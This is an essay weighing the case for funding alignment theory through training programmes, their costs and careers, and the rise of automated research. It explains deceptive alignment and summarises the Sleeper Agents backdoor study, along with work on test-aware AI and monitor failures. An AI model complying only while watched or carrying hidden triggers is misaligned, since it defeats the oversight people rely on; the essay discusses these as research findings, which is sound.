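*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes training as a search for parameter settings that score well. The resulting network might itself search, comparing possible plans and picking the one that best serves some goal. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its developers choose the goal of the training procedure but not the network's own goal, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

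A mismatch between the two goals can go unnoticed in training, as with the gridworld agent that headed for the corner instead of the cheese. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the two goals agree "inner alignment". They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which the network understands what the training procedure rewards and complies only as long as this serves its own goal.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) had five authors, all of whom continued to do alignment research. Evan Hubinger joined Anthropic, and Vladimir Mikulik went to Google DeepMind. Joar Skalse did a doctorate at Oxford on the theory of how systems learn from rewards, and Chris van Merwijk co-wrote further theoretical work on agents. Scott Garrabrant stayed at MIRI until it closed his team. He was already an established researcher in 2019, so writing the paper probably trained four people at most.

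Five people are far too few for a reliable rate. If 80 per cent of alignment theorists stayed in the field, all five members of a group this size would still be there about a third of the time. The paper was also unusually successful, which may have helped its authors find jobs. A fair sample would include everyone who wrote a theory paper that MIRI supported around that time, even if the paper is now forgotten.

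These careers show one way a theorist's judgement can matter outside research. Manifund, a charity platform, gives selected people a budget to award to projects they think promising. Hubinger was the main funder among four people who gave Timaeus its first $143,200, according to Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, and he later advised the organisation. Larger funders followed, so others came to share his opinion, but that doesn't yet show that the money has made AI safer.

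Skalse, meanwhile, wrote a criticism of singular learning theory that Timaeus included in a review of its first months. Two people who had worked on the same paper thus took different views of the same research programme. Their views may be compatible, since a funder can reasonably back a long shot that a critic expects to fail. But if people learn to choose good problems by working on theory, these two did not learn to choose the same ones.

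### Authors or readers?

The ideas in the 2019 paper reached later experiments by two routes, one of which was through researchers who read about them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and *MISR* (2024), which measures whether AI models reason about themselves to achieve a goal, both cite the paper. None of its five authors wrote either work.

Hubinger also took the ideas to Anthropic, where he led the experiment known as *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Researchers trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment was a practical test of a worry from the theory paper Hubinger had co-written. That paper contains no instructions for building such a model, and his colleagues on the large team, most of whom had not worked on the theory, brought much of the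 necessary engineering skill. Hubinger's distinctive contribution may have been to see that the experiment was worth doing.

Citations don't show which route mattered more. *MISR* cites both the 2019 paper and *Sleeper Agents*, so its researchers could have taken an idea from the theory, from the theorist-led experiment, or from both. People can also learn of an idea before publication. Hubinger and colleagues thank thirteen people for comments on drafts, including Jan Leike, who later co-led a large alignment team at OpenAI.

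The dates don't settle the question. Almost five years passed between the theory and *Sleeper Agents*, as we might expect if the idea couldn't be tested until Hubinger joined a company with the right staff and equipment. But language models also became far more capable during those years. The experiment would have been less informative on any model available in 2019, so other readers of the paper also had to wait.

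Comparing companies that hired an author with similar companies that only had the paper could help separate the author's contribution from the paper's. In an invented example, companies A and B each publish one experiment on deception a year. A hires an author, and three years later A publishes four a year and B publishes two. B's increase of one reflects everything that affected both companies, including the paper and better models. A's increase is larger by two, which is an estimate of the author's contribution. The weakness is that A may have hired the author because it already planned to do more of this work.

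MIRI's closure of its agent foundations team could help show whether researchers spread knowledge that their papers don't, because the researchers didn't choose when to leave. Waldinger's study of German universities relied on dismissals for the same reason. Someone could check whether the groups that former MIRI researchers joined then used agent foundations more than similar groups with access to the same papers. But there were so few researchers that one unusual career could determine the result.

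A small experiment would give a clearer answer. A funder could give the 2019 paper to twenty teams of similar ability and ask each to design a test for deceptive alignment. Ten of the teams, chosen at random, would also spend a day with one of the paper's authors. Judges who didn't know which teams had received help would then rate the designs. If the ratings were about equal, the paper was enough for this task. If the teams with an author did clearly better, the difference would measure what the author could add in a day. The experiment would still reveal little about what a company gains when a theorist works there for years and can tell colleagues which experiments to drop.

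## Whether the same people could be trained without funding theory

A funder who wants more skilled alignment researchers can pay for their training directly. Fellowships take months, and funding them doesn't require believing that theorems about embedded agents will be useful. Zellner's evidence suggests that people mostly take general problem-solving skills to their next job, which they can learn in almost any demanding research. A project on auditing language models would also train people, and auditors could use its findings much sooner.

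Defenders of research grants reply that nobody learns research from a course. Students have to work on an unsolved problem alongside an experienced researcher who can tell them when an idea is going nowhere. This is probably true, but good fellowships already work this way. Most MATS fellows pursue a research project that they plan with a mentor, and a research manager helps them keep to the plan. The reply therefore supports mentored research over lectures, whatever the subject. Agent foundations gives more practice in making definitions and finding counterexamples, but experimenters find out sooner when they are wrong. An empirical project is probably at least as good a training for most later jobs in alignment.

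Theory grants pay for the mentors that fellowships need. Suppose a theorist costs $200,000 a year and mentors six fellows. As long as a research grant covers the theorist's salary, the fellowship programme pays only for the fellows. If the grant ended and the programme had to employ the theorist, each fellow would cost about $33,000 more. A funder can therefore move some money from theory research to theory fellowships at little extra cost, but moving all of it would leave the fellows without experienced theorists to learn from.

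### What direct training has achieved

In 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety startup, tried to train alignment theorists directly through an incubator called Refine. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), the field needed many more approaches, but the available mentors mostly taught existing ones. Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. It would offer them a little teaching and a lot of feedback, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a philanthropic grant-maker.

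None of the five participants met that standard. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that two were pursuing their own ideas, which were not radically different from established ones, and a third was still working one out. A fourth had moved into building up the field, and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment. The organiser blamed his recruitment, among other things. He had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, so he had no real chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. A commenter pointed out that Refine's participants, unlike those at MATS, had no mentors.

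Five participants are too few to show that the lack of mentors was the problem, and the target was extremely ambitious. Turning one newcomer in ten into the founder of a new research agenda would be a remarkable success for a programme, but even at that rate, about six in ten groups of five would include no such person. Refine did reasonably well by ordinary standards. Its participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all of them thought the programme was more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

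The organiser still decided against a second cohort. He had come to think that training new researchers left the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, and he preferred to work on it himself. With other programmes already training people, he evidently expected more from his own findings than from the researchers he could train.

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a project with an experienced lead. One recent camp had 130 participants and 26 projects, which AI Safety Camp describes as ranging from agent foundations to copyright litigation. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps to find out how many researchers the camps had created. Twenty-one of them had published on AI or AI safety only after attending, not counting work from the camp itself. Thirteen of the 21 already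 had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

Arb Research settled on a rate of 5 to 10 per cent and a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, but other readings of the same data give very different costs. The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. If the camp deserves credit for all 21 people, a new researcher could cost as little as $3,000. Four of 24 respondents to a separate survey called the camp pivotal. If those four were the only participants out of 249 whose careers it changed, the rate falls to 1.6 per cent and the cost could reach $187,000.

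The assessment also didn't measure how good the new researchers were. AI Safety Camp commissioned it from Arb Research, which disclosed that its directors were alumni of the camp. One of them, Gavin Leech, appears in it as a typical researcher the camp produced.

### What a place costs

| Route | Length | Reported cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | A few weeks | $600 to $3,000 |
| MATS, an additional place in summer 2025 | About 10 weeks | $35,000 |
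| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $27,000, plus housing, meals and travel |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | About $30,000, plus housing, meals and travel |
| LTFF grant for improving one's skills | 1 year | $53,000 |
| American doctoral student | 1 year | About $60,000 |

The figure for the camp is its proposed budget divided by 100 participants, and it doesn't include the value of their time. The LTFF and doctoral figures come from Arb Research. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS, put the cost of an additional place at $35,000. For the 2026 programmes, the table adds the stipend to the computing budget. MATS offered summer fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and advertised a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing for the autumn.

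Computing makes up more than half of the autumn total. A fellow who works with pencil and paper needs almost none of it and would cost about $11,500 before housing, meals and travel. In terms of money alone, theorists are cheaper to train than experimenters.

They may take longer, though. In 2024, 36 MATS fellows stayed on for four more months, and MATS found that most felt they had only just begun to make progress when the first ten weeks ended. About three-quarters then published something, counting blog posts and code. At most half the group answered the surveys behind these findings. Someone who first has to learn the mathematics of singular learning theory will have made even less progress after ten weeks.

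AFFINE, a programme that set out to give newcomers time for foundational work, argues that because most programmes need results within months, people who could have done such work choose easier and less important problems. A four-year doctorate avoids this but costs about $240,000, which would pay for nearly seven places at MATS. But direct training can also last longer. Kidd says MATS wants to start a residency of one to two years, which would give a theorist much of the time that a research grant gives.

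### People who would have succeeded anyway

The cost of a place on a training programme is a poor guide to the cost of adding a researcher to the field, because programmes try to pick people who will do well. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that it had become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Many of the people MATS accepts would probably have entered the field another way.

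Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship at $35,000 each, and 80 of them later work on alignment. That looks like $44,000 per researcher. But suppose 65 out of 100 equally good applicants who were turned away also end up in alignment. The fellowship then added 15 researchers, at $233,000 each. (Only the price of a place is real here.)

The careers of American doctors are a good example of how to measure this. During the Vietnam War, young doctors could meet their military obligation by doing research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for two or three years, and the NIH had far more applicants than places. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2021) followed 3,075 doctors who applied between 1965 and 1975. It compared participants with applicants who passed the first round of selection but didn't get a place, adjusting for measured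 differences between the groups. Participants were about twice as likely to choose a research-focused job after their training, and they published more and won more grants over their careers.

The comparison removes much of the effect of selection, since both groups wanted to go and had passed the same screening. Some may remain, because in later rounds the NIH may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in the records. The draft also makes the case unusual. Many applicants presumably wanted to avoid Vietnam more than they wanted to do research, so the programme could make researchers of doctors who had never planned to do research. People who apply to an alignment fellowship mostly want to work on alignment already, so there is less room to change their minds.

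Other fields have run smaller versions of this design. In *Building capacity*, Vinson, Clyne and colleagues (2019) compared 197 people who took a week-long course in health research methods with 125 rejected applicants with similar application scores. *Broadening participation* followed students from two American undergraduate science programmes for 20 years. They completed PhDs at a substantially higher rate than students matched with them on 11 characteristics, but according to the paper, unmeasured differences may have contributed.

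An alignment programme could copy the NIH study if it kept the scores of everyone who reached its final round and looked up their careers five years later. Whoever judged the careers shouldn't know who had been accepted. A lottery among borderline applicants would be better, since those accepted and those rejected would then differ only by chance.

Alignment theory has too few people for a single programme to run such a study. It would need about 140 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 80 and 65 per cent. PIBBSS had five alignment theorists in its 2024 cohort, and at that rate it would take 28 years to train 140. Several programmes would have to agree on common records and pool them.

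Even a study that assigned fellowships by a perfect lottery could mislead if the number of jobs were fixed. Suppose two equally good applicants want the only opening at a safety institute, and the one with the fellowship gets it. The study would count the hire as an alignment researcher gained through the fellowship, although the institute would otherwise have hired the other applicant. MATS acknowledges a gap between the number of safety positions and the number of people who want them, so this could easily happen. The study would also have to check whether organisations did more or better work because of the additional candidates.

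Comparing accepted with rejected applicants shows what a place on a programme adds, but a funder choosing between theory and empirical work needs a different comparison. *Integrating clinical and research training in child psychiatry* (Calhoun, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) came close to the right design by comparing 30 trainees on one programme with 60 people whom it had ranked about as highly but who trained elsewhere. An equivalent study in alignment would take people offered both a theory fellowship and an empirical one, and compare those who chose theory with those who didn't. The two groups would still differ in taste, but both programmes would have judged everyone in them able enough.

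### Mathematicians who come for the theory

Theory might also bring in people who would otherwise never have worked on alignment. A mathematician who enjoys proofs and dislikes programming may have no interest in testing chatbots but be curious about agents that have to reason about themselves. Liokumovich, the geometer whom PIBBSS connected with singular learning theory, is a plausible example. If theory has this effect, comparing equally good applicants who did and didn't receive a theory fellowship will miss it, because some people in both groups applied only because the theory existed.

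Nobody seems to have measured how common such people are. Anthropic's fellowship for safety research attracts mathematicians and physicists to empirical projects, according to Granted AI, a website about grants. The fellowship requires neither a PhD nor experience in machine learning, but it requires strong programming in Python, which would exclude some pure mathematicians. Refine's experience also suggests that an abstract subject doesn't bring in outsiders if the organisers advertise only to people who are already interested.

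Rejected applicants could again provide evidence. If most people a theory programme turns down go on to an empirical one, they would have come to alignment anyway. If they go back to pure mathematics, theory was what attracted them. A funder could also try cheaper ways to attract mathematicians than multi-year research grants. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended $200,000 for a 2025 conference on theoretical alignment research.

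Theory funding's ability to attract people to alignment supports the trained-people claim less than it seems to, because people who will work on alignment only if they can do theory are also the least likely to move on to evaluations or audits. Their value then depends on their theorems or on the students they teach, and a funder who doubts the findings has little reason to pay to attract them. The argument works best for people whose interests change after they arrive. Someone might come for the mathematics, become worried about the problem, and then be willing to do whatever seems most useful.

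### Why companies pay for training

The economist Gary Becker, who distinguished general from specific skills, argued that employers in a competitive market won't pay for general training, because they must then pay the trained worker what rivals would offer, which leaves them nothing to cover the cost of the training. Workers therefore pay for it themselves by accepting low wages, as doctoral students do. MATS once lowered its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour and says it did so because of feedback from alumni, who apparently thought people would still join at the lower rate.

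Anthropic spends a great deal on its fellows, although Becker's theory predicts that AI companies will spend little on teaching general research skills. The computing budget is roughly $60,000 per fellowship and the total is more than $75,000 for four months, according to Granted AI. The total is probably well over $100,000, since the British stipend of £2,310 a week adds about £39,000 over 17 weeks to the computing budget.

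A company can recover that money in several ways. The fellows do research it may want anyway, and some of what they learn is specific to its models and tools. The company also finds out which fellows are good before its rivals do. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in the 1990s that this last advantage can make general training profitable, because a firm can keep its best trainees without paying them their full worth.

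These incentives favour people the company might want to hire and topics it wants to study. A company has much less reason to train a government evaluator, an independent auditor who will check its safety cases, or a theorist whose results will be free to everyone. Public money can do the most good by training these people. The remaining gap in interpretability is probably small for people who can program well, because companies already compete for them. The gap is much larger in agent foundations, but that may be partly because few employers have a use for the skills.

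### More money or more people?

Additional research money doesn't always buy additional research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) points out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. When the US government spent more, a significant part of the money therefore raised wages, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was related to defence. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Firms without federal money also had to pay more for their scientists, so public research displaced some private research. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* notes that civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise in pay.

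Suppose 100 theorists earn $100,000 each, and funders raise total spending on salaries from $10 million to $12 million. If a 10 per cent rise in pay attracts only 5 per cent more theorists, the $12 million will employ about 106 people at $113,000 each. Funders pay about $320,000 for each additional theorist, because most of the extra $2 million goes to raises for the original 100.

How far this applies to alignment theory depends on the year and on the researchers' experience. A grant to Demski when he was out of work in 2024 would have employed an experienced theorist without raising anyone's pay. Once Resolution began hiring in 2026, a second large grant to hire the same kind of people might mainly have raised their salaries. The rise in applications to MATS suggests that beginners are plentiful, so fellowships can expand without raising stipends, at least until they run out of mentors.

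Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, compared two kinds of subsidy. A grant to hire researchers raises demand for them, while a fellowship adds to the supply. When experienced researchers are scarce, the fellowship is the better choice, even though its benefits come later. A theory grant can do both if it pays for doctoral students or junior staff, and a funder could make that a condition. Higher pay may also attract newcomers over a decade or so, but alignment funders may not want to wait that long.

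### When a company hires the trainee

Some people trained with public money take safety jobs at the companies that build the most powerful models. On Pavitt's view, this is how the benefit should spread. A researcher inside the company can also work on models that outsiders can't examine closely. A funder who wanted alumni to avoid these companies would cut off an important route by which the research could make AI safer.

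Critics can reply that the public is then paying for something the company would have bought for itself. Anthropic's staff mentor some of the fellows at MATS, a programme that philanthropic donors fund heavily. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the places where those fellows often end up. Anthropic gives its employees' time, but it can also assess possible recruits over a long period while MATS covers most of their costs. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten similarly complains about government grants to firms, arguing that officials should get no credit for funding projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Wallsten admits that this rule would be hard to apply, since it requires knowing what the firm would have done without the grant.

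Whether the critics are right depends on how the company decides the size of its safety team. If it has 50 safety posts that it will fill regardless, public training saves it money on recruitment and may lower the salaries it has to offer, but adds nobody to the team. If it would open a fifty-first post for an excellent candidate, training can add someone. Most of those who took the MATS extension in 2024 hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. The supply of good candidates was apparently not enough to make companies open more posts that year, although only 18 people answered the follow-up.

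A programme could ask companies to repay the cost of a place when they hire a fellow. Arb Research gives base salaries of $200,000 to $300,000 for technical staff at private organisations, so a fee of $35,000 would be 12 to 18 per cent of a year's pay. A company that valued the training could easily afford it, and the programme could spend the money on someone no company would have trained. The fee should apply only to companies, because a government institute that evaluates companies' models can't pay such salaries and may already struggle to compete for the same people.

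## Training time and the automation of research

The young doctors who went to the NIH during the Vietnam War had decades of work ahead of them when they finished, as did most of the graduates in Arora and colleagues' study. Pavitt's argument depends on such long careers, because a skill that takes years to learn must be used for years to be worth learning. People who start training in alignment theory now may have much less time to use it, since AI systems have begun to do research.

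### Training times and forecasts

Forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do a researcher's whole job range from a few years to several decades. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive progress assume AI systems will soon do AI research. Each improvement would then speed up the next. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, considers this loop the most frightening possibility. If AI systems accelerate capabilities research while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans", the humans will probably run out of time.

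The automation of research may come later because most of the successes so far are on tasks that can be scored automatically, and nobody knows how long it will take to extend them to questions that can't. Some experiments are also slow no matter how quickly the researcher thinks. For example, a dangerous behaviour that appears only after an AI system has worked for several days takes several days to observe.

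The table compares some routes into the field under two invented dates for full automation, the end of 2029 and the end of 2046. Everyone starts in January 2027.

| Route | Length | Working years left if automation comes in 2029 | Working years left if it comes in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship with a one-year extension | 15 months | 1¾ | 18¾ |
| Postdoc | 2 years | 1 | 18 |
| Doctorate | 4 years | None | 16 |
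| Doctorate, then postdoc | 6 years | None | 14 |

If automation comes late, a doctorate leaves about 15 per cent fewer working years than a fellowship, a loss that better training could easily make up for. If it comes early, the doctoral student is still a year from finishing when the job disappears. The table somewhat understates the value of long training, because doctoral students do useful research before they graduate. It also overstates the advantage of the fellowship, which can be short only because its participants arrive with most of the mathematics they need. Someone like Liokumovich, who already had a career in geometry, can start work on alignment theory within months under either forecast.

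### Replacement or more to do

AI systems are unlikely to take over a researcher's tasks all at once, and partial automation could make trained researchers either more or less valuable. Suppose a theorist spends 5 weeks choosing a project, 35 on proofs and experiments, and 10 checking and interpreting the results, and so completes one project a year. If AI cuts the proofs and experiments to 5 weeks of the theorist's time, a project takes 20 weeks and the theorist can finish two and a half a year.

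Whether the field then needs more theorists depends on how many projects are worth doing. For 100 projects a year, it needed 100 theorists before and now needs 40. If quicker proofs and experiments make 400 projects worthwhile, it needs 160. The mathematician Terence Tao expects something like the second case. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he imagines "big mathematics", large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. Neither calculation applies once AI systems can also choose the questions and judge the answers.

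Some people already plan for the possibility that AI will replace them. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 a mathematician named van Doorn thought he was still better at mathematics than an AI but might not be for long. He concluded that he had to finish his projects now if he wanted them to be his own.

Automating research may also change how people learn. Pavitt's third premise is that people acquire judgement by doing research, and a student who leaves every proof to a model may never acquire it. But a student who gets twenty results a year instead of four finds out five times as often whether they chose a good problem. This could make training in interpretability theory much faster. It would help less in agent foundations, where the slow part is finding out whether a theorem was worth proving.

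### Ten problems with a score

As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI systems on practical alignment research. They reported the results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* in August 2026. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training). For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open model.

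Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed one of its own, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours and could see what the other four agents had found. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. For example, a method that raised the rate of honest answers from 40 to 70 per cent would close half the gap. Each failure had several benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean across them. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark, 50 per cent on another and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 43 per cent.

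The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. For each failure, the best-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. An earlier Anthropic study found that agents outperformed human researchers on another scored problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

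For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for the same benchmarks. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

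Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best of many noisy measurements exaggerates the result. If 150 methods all truly closed 20 per cent of the gap, and the measurements had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best would appear to close about 33 per cent. Noise of that size couldn't produce 85 per cent, but the chance to learn from failed attempts could explain much of the difference. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

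In a second comparison, thirty runs each began from an experienced researcher's idea about which method to try, and in another thirty the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This result is more worrying than the first for anyone who hopes that people will keep the creative part of research.

People had made the more important choices before the agents started, though. They decided which failures to study and what counted as each one, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark. They also had to interpret the results. The models became worse at following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases, but these drops passed the automatic check because it couldn't reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The score doesn't show whether a more honest model that follows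 fewer instructions is an improvement, so people have to judge that. The version of the study titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) makes a narrower claim, about well-characterized failures, that this evidence supports.

### Two questions without one

Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further money for experiments. It could search the web but couldn't find the answer there. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's version as if reviewing it for the conference.

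The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested these on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, although they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

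This is very close to the judgement that Pavitt thought people learn by doing research, such as knowing whether an approach that has failed for three months is worth a fourth. The graders could tell it was missing because they had spent months on the same questions. AI systems were still of some use as critics. Automated reviewers read the drafts in dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

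The test used only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. The result therefore doesn't establish how often agents fail at open-ended research. It does show that a model that can beat experienced researchers on a scored task can still do poor work when it has to decide what would count as an answer. Alignment theory has many more questions of that kind. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

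### Seven hundred manuscripts

Mathematics lies between the two, because a very hard problem can still have a precise statement and a checkable answer. The blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computing needed to solve ten open problems would cost roughly $2,000. That is less than two weeks of a MATS fellow's stipend, although people then helped to prepare the manuscripts.

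In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, by a model it had not released. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, and the group did not endorse the results.

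OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

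Models can now write proofs so easily that there are too few experts to read them, at least for now. If 400 manuscripts need checking by hand and each takes a mathematician two weeks, the checking would take 800 weeks, or about 16 years of one person's work. The shortage may not last, because models also write Lean proofs, which a computer can check overnight.

A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

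This kind of mismatch would matter more in alignment theory, where the main difficulty is often determining whether a definition fits the real system. A computer could verify the quantilizer bound in moments, but it could not verify the catastrophe rate that the bound assumes.

Agent foundations researchers have so far found AI systems much less useful than the October manuscripts suggest. In *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a forum discussion, one researcher wrote that a colleague tries to hand work to language models at least once a day. The models are good at finding known facts, and occasionally combine several into a dense but conceptually simple proof. They have also greatly sped up the pair's programming. But they remain "almost always useless" for anything new, because they produce relevant-sounding words that don't make sense together. Asked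 about newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a participant replied that it was too early to tell, although the models had improved at tasks that earlier ones already did fairly well.

These are a few people's impressions, which go out of date quickly, but they fit the experiments, in which AI systems did best when someone else had already stated the problem. If this pattern continues, skill at proving theorems will lose value sooner than skill at choosing definitions. Skill at running experiments may lose value too. If agents write and run the experiments, an audit team that could hire only one new member might do better with the decision theorist than with the interpretability theorist.

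### Who can judge conceptual work?

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. For some work, they only need to check whether a number has improved, as in the experiment with ten failures. For what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they can use well-established methods such as experiments and proofs. Conceptual research has no such number or methods, so they have to evaluate it by thinking about it. Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. He expects conceptual alignment research to be harder to automate because nobody can easily tell whether an AI system has done it well.

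Trained theorists can tell a good concept from an empty one, which seems to preserve a job for them but could also help to automate their work. Carlsmith notes that developers may need examples of good work and feedback from experts to automate alignment research, and that the field is young and has little of either. A theorist who grades AI-written research could therefore help to train a system that does far more research than the theorist could.

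But Carlsmith's reason for thinking this work hard to automate is also a reason to doubt the theorists' own judgments. He thinks people have a weak record of reaching agreement and making clear progress in conceptual fields such as philosophy. If thinking about a problem is an unreliable way to evaluate AI-written answers, it is no more reliable for evaluating a colleague's. For example, Hubinger and Skalse had worked on the same theory paper but came to different views of singular learning theory.

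*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) makes a stronger version of this point about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training an AI system to satisfy human reviewers removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining mistakes may also be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model.

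In the early stages of automation, Bowkis and colleagues expect people to set the targets and decide whether the combined evidence shows that a system is safe. Later, people would evaluate whole bodies of AI-written research, much as a funding body evaluates the results of a grant. Both jobs require checking assumptions, such as whether two monitors fail independently. A theorist trained to check assumptions may do these jobs better than most people, but still not well enough.

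A funder could test whether training in alignment theory makes people better at judging AI-written safety arguments. It could collect 60 such arguments, have specialists plant a serious error in half of them, and give them all to ten theorists and ten equally experienced experimenters. If theorists caught 70 per cent of the errors and experimenters 50 per cent, with similar numbers of false alarms, that would be good evidence that the training helps. The test's weakness is that specialists can only plant errors they can think of, and the dangerous ones may be different. Until someone runs it, the difficulty of conceptual work is a reason to want good judges, but it doesn't show that years of alignment theory produce them.

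The role may also be temporary. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do a lot of empirical research on how to evaluate AI-written work, and that better evaluation methods will then make it safe to automate conceptual research. Theorists would be most valuable in the years before that, which favours people who are already trained or nearly so.

### AI systems as readers

Pavitt's first two premises are that using a finding takes skill and that people can't get most of this skill from reading. An AI system that can apply a published result without a skilled person weakens both. For example, Scientific American reported that the key step in one of the mathematical results by OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI benefited from the 2019 paper's idea without hiring its co-author Andreas Thom, who called Astra's result "creative and at the same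 time elementary".

The experiment with ten failures offers weak evidence of the same kind. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance. The agents also relied heavily on what they read, and 98 per cent of their methods on sycophancy followed an approach that other researchers had published in 2023.

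If the companies in Arora and colleagues' study made little direct use of university papers because nobody there could understand them, AI systems could help such companies use the papers again. The engineers who couldn't estimate the local learning coefficient until they hired someone might now get working code from a model given the papers. Alignment researchers took more than ten years to take up the theory in Watanabe's book in earnest, and they may take up the next such book sooner. Theory grants would then have more of their effect through papers and less through the people they train. This includes harmful effects, since a company can use its AI systems to search theory papers for ways to make its models more powerful.

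An AI system can read only what someone has written down, and papers usually report the approach that worked. Often only the people who tried the failed approaches remember them. While this remains true, a newcomer who wants to know why nobody pursues an idea about embedded agents that looks promising will learn more from a former member of MIRI's theory team than from a model that has read everything the team published.

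## Estimating the value of the people and choosing grants accordingly

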